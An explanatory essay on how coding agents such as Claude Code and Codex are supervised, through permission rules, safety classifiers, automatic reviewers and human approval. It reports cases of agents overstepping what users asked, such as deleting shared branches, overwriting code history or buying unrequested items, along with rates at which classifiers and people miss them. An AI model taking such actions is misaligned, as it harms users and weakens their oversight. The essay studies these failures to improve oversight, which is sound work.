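Suppose a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and prepares a command to delete them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this command goes through the following steps:

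1. The program applies fixed permission rules. A rule can forbid an action in every mode or force a question to the user. Reading files needs no review, and neither do most edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Deleting branches on a server does not fall under these exemptions.
2. A classifier, which is a separate language model, judges the action. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it looks again and reasons about the case before deciding.
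3. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. Here it should find out whether the user meant only the branches on their own machine.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. If it is running without a user, it stops.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. It also does not read the results of earlier commands. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it.

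On 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4 per cent. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17 per cent), but with so few cases the true rate could easily be 10 or 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

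Under the act-or-ask rule for a single decision, a system either acts or asks, and asking always takes some of the operator's time. Auto mode can also block an action. Usually the agent then just makes another attempt, so Anthropic can use a stricter classifier than it could if every block interrupted somebody. In other ways, auto mode is simpler than a competence-aware system. It does not compare the expected costs of its options or learn how a particular user responds, and its limits of three and twenty blocks apply regardless of what the classifier blocked. The return to manual approval is also a handover to the user, who will not be there to respond if they have left the agent running overnight.

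OpenAI's Codex has a similar system. It runs most commands in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent went too far, but OpenAI did not test people on the same cases.

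*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, objects that users' only alternative to constant prompts is often an automatic reviewer they have little or no control over. This is only partly true of auto mode. Users can add rules, name the servers they trust and change the list of actions to block, but the classifier's instructions for interpreting consent are the same for everyone.

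### Testing people and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how human testers and auto mode handled the same dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode blocked.

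| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and auto mode caught 937 (89 per cent). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode caught.

The testers also became less vigilant as prompts accumulated, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without reading, probably explains much of the decline. But Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If the timing was not random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

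The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to be due to chance, but the design limits how far the result applies to ordinary work. The testers were not risking their own projects, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Developers may be more careful with their own files, or less careful if they have already approved thousands of prompts. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours the classifier because it has more trouble judging whether a user has consented to a command than whether the command is dangerous. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The 0.4 per cent rate of false blocks comes from other data and an earlier version of the classifier.

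Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the commands.

People did much better in a smaller experiment with different questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve each action stopped 59.6 per cent of those seven.

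Several differences could account for the better result. Yan described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so people had reason to stay alert. The two experiments suggest that human review depends heavily on what people see and how often they see it. The 13.6 per cent figure describes one kind of prompt in one setting and is not a general measure of human oversight.

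### What approval rates can and cannot show

Users approve 97 per cent of single permission prompts in Claude Code. On its own, this is weak evidence for Anthropic's view that many of them click by reflex, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 per cent if that share of the proposed actions were harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not tire, approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. The experiment with dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known.

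Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. Many of the rejected plans are probably requests for a different design, since the button for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change. Few of these rejections may have anything to do with safety, and the higher rate does not necessarily mean that users read plans more closely. It shows that users engage with plans, but nobody has reported how often they notice a dangerous step in one.

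Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

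These percentages are shares of the flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose 63 out of every 100,000 sessions end in serious harm in both modes, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 of every 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, although the modes are equally safe. The real flagging rates may be very different, but readers need them to compare the modes. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

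Auto mode is an alternative to running commands without review as well as to reviewing them carefully. According to Anthropic's figures for mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about commands. A classifier that misses one dangerous action in nine is a clear improvement for these users, but Anthropic's own engineers concede that it is arguably a step backwards for a developer who reads every command.

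### When the request leaves out the limits

Many harmful actions look routine and are wrong only because of a fact the user never mentioned. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files for a range of projects without mentioning that some of the files belong to a colleague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic reviewers of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks of this kind, many deliberately ambiguous. In total, the agents proposed 143 actions on things they should have left alone. The reviewers approved 54 per cent of these in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex.

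The researchers then added the missing limits to each request, such as a rule that the agent may delete only this user's files. The reviewers judged the same actions with and without these limits.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
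| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting figure for Claude Code differs from the 54 per cent in the live runs because its reviewer did not always give the same answer. There were only 24 forbidden actions, and the reviewer missed 10, 13 or 16 of them on different occasions.

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error. Changing a threshold normally reduces one but increases the other, since a stricter reviewer blocks more good actions along with the bad. Using a more capable model was no substitute for stating the limits. Codex's reviewer approved 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. This makes sense, because 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, and better reasoning cannot reliably recover an unstated rule. A human reviewer who did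 not know the rules would presumably have missed many of these actions too.

When the agents repeated whole tasks with the limits in the request, none of the 384 runs included a forbidden action. The limits therefore helped more when given before the agent acted than when used during review. But Yang and colleagues wrote the limits from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some, and the experiment does not show how an agent could identify the missing ones.

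A known limit does not always determine whether an action is approved. Codex's reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. With the limits stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible. A meta level that weighs expected harms will behave this way by design, but a user who has said "only my files" probably means it as a rule.

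### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.

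Anthropic attributes experienced users' higher interruption rate to a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action can refuse one and rarely needs to interrupt. But experienced users may also set harder tasks that go wrong more often, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the rate does not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

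Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), while only 11 per cent of stops were requests for approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent). Claude itself made these classifications, and a higher rate of questions on hard tasks does not prove that the questions were useful. The balance between questions and interruptions may also have changed since, because auto mode now encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarification.

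*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a different impression. This Stanford-led study collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and found that agents rarely stop to ask. Users interrupted in 4.5 per cent of turns and objected afterwards in 45.7 per cent, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The two studies can both be right, since agents may rarely ask questions and still do so more often than users interrupt, and *SWE-chat* covers several agents. Much of the supervision in these sessions took place after the agent had finished, which is safe only if the user can still undo the work.

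Surveys suggest that many users know their attention is limited. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves favourably in such answers, so the real decline may be larger.

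This is a problem for any system that learns from approvals, as the competence-aware delivery robot does. A user who clicks "allow" fifty times because a deadline is near gives the system the same data as one who has considered each request and trusts the agent. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. Refusals are also ambiguous. One of their interviewees refused several requests while fixing a fault, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. A refusal can mean "not this command" or "not this whole approach", and a yes-or-no prompt does not let the user say which.

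### Fewer questions about larger choices

One response to approval fatigue is to ask less often, in the hope that people will pay more attention to each question. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives this idea some theoretical support. In its model, every question tires the reviewer, so a system that escalates more can be less safe. The experiments are less encouraging. Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start of a session. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved the routine actions, so people answered 10 questions instead of 18, but they stopped 53.9 per cent of the unwanted actions, no better than the group that answered all 18.

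Setting rules in advance did not help either. A third group in Yan's study set rules for whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they stopped only about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions. Some members of this group were recruited later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

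The stronger case for asking less often is that the questions are poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything the script does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Sending a file to a colleague may be harmless unless the agent copied customer records into it earlier.

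A plan can supply some of that context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that users see the most informative displays when approving plans and file edits, while most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A plan is also a natural place to set the limits that Yang and colleagues found missing. An agent could ask once whose files it may delete, and the classifier could then enforce the answer for the rest of the task. The person would provide information only they have, and the classifier would handle the repetitive checking, which it did far better than the testers.

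A weakness of plan approval is that the user agrees to the work before any of it has been done. The agent may discover halfway through that the plan will not work, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the finished result. Some large choices come up after the work has begun, and an agent that asks only about the plan will miss them.

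People also lose detailed knowledge of the work when they stop reviewing it. In the Stanford collection, sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as code they wrote with the agent. Different kinds of project may account for part of the difference. A classifier that judges whether a command is permitted does not check the code for these flaws, and most edits inside the project folder are never sent to it. Someone therefore still has to read or test the code, even if the commands that produced it ran without a person's approval.

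How much detail a person should review therefore depends on what an error could damage and whether anyone could repair it. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice works only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. This is a hard limit that does not depend on a person's attention or a classifier's accuracy. It also restricts what the agent can do, since an agent without access to the live database cannot repair it.
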